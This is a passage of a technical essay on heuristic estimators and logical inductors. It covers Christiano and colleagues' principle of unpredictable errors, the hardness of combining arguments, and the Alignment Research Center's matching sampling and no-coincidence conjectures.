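A logical inductor is partly protected against such selection. If the selected claims are all theorems and an efficient program can list them, the inductor's prices for them approach 1 by provability induction. To keep causing errors, the person must select claims in a way that no efficient program can reproduce.

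A third kind of error arises when the idealised reasoner has different evidence or a different prior. Christiano and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of landing heads, p, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. After a toss, an observer who knows only how p is distributed gives heads a probability of 1/2. A second observer, who knows p, gives it probability p, and a third, who saw the toss, gives it 0 or 1. The first observer's best estimate of either probability is 1/2, and more computing time would not reduce the expected squared error, which is 1/12 for the second observer's probability and 1/4 for the third's.

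If the idealised reasoner has a different prior from ours, that can be a reason not to defer to it at all. We can know exactly what it would conclude without having any reason to agree, as with the module that always gave the hidden bit a probability of 0.7.

### Unpredictable errors

A bounded estimator that must sometimes be wrong might still meet a weaker requirement, that it should not be able to predict its own errors. Christiano and colleagues call this the principle of unpredictable errors and apply it to heuristic estimators. A heuristic estimator G is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs an estimate G(Y | Π). The arguments may be calculations, proofs, or considerations that fall short of proof. G doesn't look for arguments itself, just as a proof checker doesn't look for proofs. The idealised reasoner here is G with more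 arguments.

In the running example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, G should estimate each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and the sum as 90. A calculation shows that the digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the exact answer.

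The first formal version of the principle is iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

When G has seen only the smaller set of arguments, its estimate of what it would conclude from the larger set must equal its current estimate. For example, after seeing only the digit for √101, G should expect its estimate after the next digit to be 90.5.

Error orthogonality is stricter. For any other expression X, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ that are both part of Π,

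G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is the error in G's estimate of Y, and the second is its estimate of X. As in the orthogonality form for optimal estimators, G could use an expected product other than 0 to improve its estimate of Y. Π₁ must be part of Π because G can't be expected to use information it lacks. Let X be the digit for √101, and suppose that Π₁ contains the calculation of that digit but Π is empty. If the digit is high, G's estimate of 90 for Y is probably too low. With Π empty, G should estimate the product as 8.25, the variance of a random digit.

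The diagonal argument is consistent with iterated estimation. Let Y be 1 if G's estimate of Y from no arguments is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. That estimate must be wrong by at least 1/2, and a record of G's own calculation would let G correct it to 0 or 1. If the first estimate is 1/2, iterated estimation requires only that G, before it has the record, expects the corrected estimate to average 1/2. G cannot avoid the error, but it may be unable to predict whether its first estimate is too high or too low.

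The two conditions also have problems. G could satisfy iterated estimation with a hard-coded rule that outputs its current estimate whenever the expression is one of its own estimates from a larger set of arguments. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how G handles expressions in general. They leave open whether such a rule would still work if G must also handle sums correctly and respect proofs. Even the simplest consequences of the conditions concern expressions that contain G's own code, so they are little help to someone still designing G.

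### Two arguments that are hard to combine

They therefore try a condition called accuracy, which replaces G's opinion of its errors with an average over a known distribution of expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

If X is always 1, accuracy with respect to X means that f is right on average. If X is f itself, it means that multiplying f by a constant can't reduce its mean squared error, and f is then called self-accurate. Optimal polynomial-time estimators nearly meet such conditions for every efficient test, whereas here the list of tests may be short. For example, let Y be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The estimate 3b is right on average and self-accurate, but it is not accurate with respect to a, because its error is 2a.

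The difficulty appears when an estimator has to combine two arguments. Take n normally distributed variables with mean zero that may be correlated, and estimate the average of their product. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For four variables, with s₁₂ for the covariance of the first two and so on, it is

s₁₂s₃₄ + s₁₃s₂₄ + s₁₄s₂₃

For 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms. We can use an argument to add up many of them quickly. If we split the variables into five groups of four and form pairs only within groups, multiplying five sums of three terms each covers 243 terms at once.

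Suppose one argument covers the first two terms of the four-variable sum and another covers the last two. Adding their results counts the middle term twice. If the covariances are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, linear regression gives each result a weight of 2/3. More generally, if each argument covers t terms and they share c of them, the weight is t/(t + c). It is 1 when the arguments don't overlap and 1/2 when they are identical, so we need to know c to choose the weight.

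Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof turns a formula into two arguments. The terms of the first correspond to the ways of assigning true or false to the variables, and the terms of the second correspond to the ways of satisfying each clause separately. The shared terms correspond to the solutions.

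This rules out an efficient general method only for weighted sums of the two results, and only if #P-hard problems have no efficient solution. The paper conjectures that no other efficient method of combining them is accurate either. We can estimate the overlap by drawing random terms from one argument and checking whether the other covers them. This gives an approximately accurate combination, but it can take exponential time when the arguments are nearly the same.

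The second test case is the permanent of a square matrix. To calculate it, we multiply one entry from each row, all in different columns, and add up the products for every such choice. Three quick estimates use the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole matrix, respectively. Regression combines them accurately, but the result can be negative even when no entry of the matrix is negative. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, it is about −0.002, although the permanent is 0. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate gives 0 for this matrix. This formula has a natural justification, but it isn't accurate in the required sense.

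They reject accuracy for these reasons and because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary, but they have no replacement that satisfies them. Rejecting accuracy seems right for an estimator that has to combine whatever arguments it receives. The barrier does not contradict Kosoy and Appel's existence theorem, which allows a small margin of error and advice computed in advance.

A working heuristic estimator could estimate a stronger reasoner directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a summary of the 2024 paper, describes a slow neural network that we trust and a fast one that we don't. The two give similar answers on familiar questions. The estimator would receive an argument explaining why they agree and a record of the fast network's calculation on a new question. It would use these to estimate the slow network's answer without running that network. If the reason for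 their agreement applied to the new question, the estimate would be close to the fast network's answer. Otherwise, it could differ.

### Explanations in place of samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to a more concrete goal, which *ARC progress update matching sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The aim is to estimate a function's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same time, without assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. The researchers call such estimates "mechanistic", though they have no formal definition of this.

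The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example in which each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. We want the average score up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic method counts every unchecked number as 0, on the presumption that the two scores balance and that one number's score carries no information about another's. Its estimate is therefore 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

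If the presumption is right, the second estimate is much better, because a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance here, with the average tending to 0 as the range grows. Where such a presumption fails, the researchers expect that a further argument could show why.

Researchers have made progress on random problems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives algorithms for doing this in MLPs, which are simple neural networks, with many units per layer and random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that are competitive with sampling on several problems, including estimating the permanents of random matrices. The 2024 barrier to accurately combining any two arguments remains, because matching sampling on random matrices is a different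 task.

The choice of question or function can also cause problems. If we ask only one question about a function, the "explanation" given to the estimator could simply contain the answer, so the 2025 update requires one explanation to serve for a question drawn at random from many. As for the function, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. An estimator that sees only the scrambled code would then have no structure to work with.

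The proposed remedy is to give the estimator a record of how the function came about. The 2026 paper on random networks conjectures that, for any parameters, a mechanistic method given a record of how they were trained or selected can match every other method of estimation. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. The paper calls the conjecture bold, and results on random weights are only weak evidence for it, because those weights have not been trained or selected.

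The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states part of this hope as a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output, acting on strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random circuit should send about one in 2ⁿ of them to an output that also ends in n zeros. With n = 10, we would expect 1,024 such cases, and the chance of having none is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checker that accepts every circuit with no such cases when given a suitable short piece of advice about that circuit. For 99% of random circuits, no such advice would make the checker accept.

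*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. But even the strongest form would guarantee only that a short explanation exists when a heuristic estimate fails this badly. A bounded estimator might be able to check that explanation quickly but have no practical way to find it.
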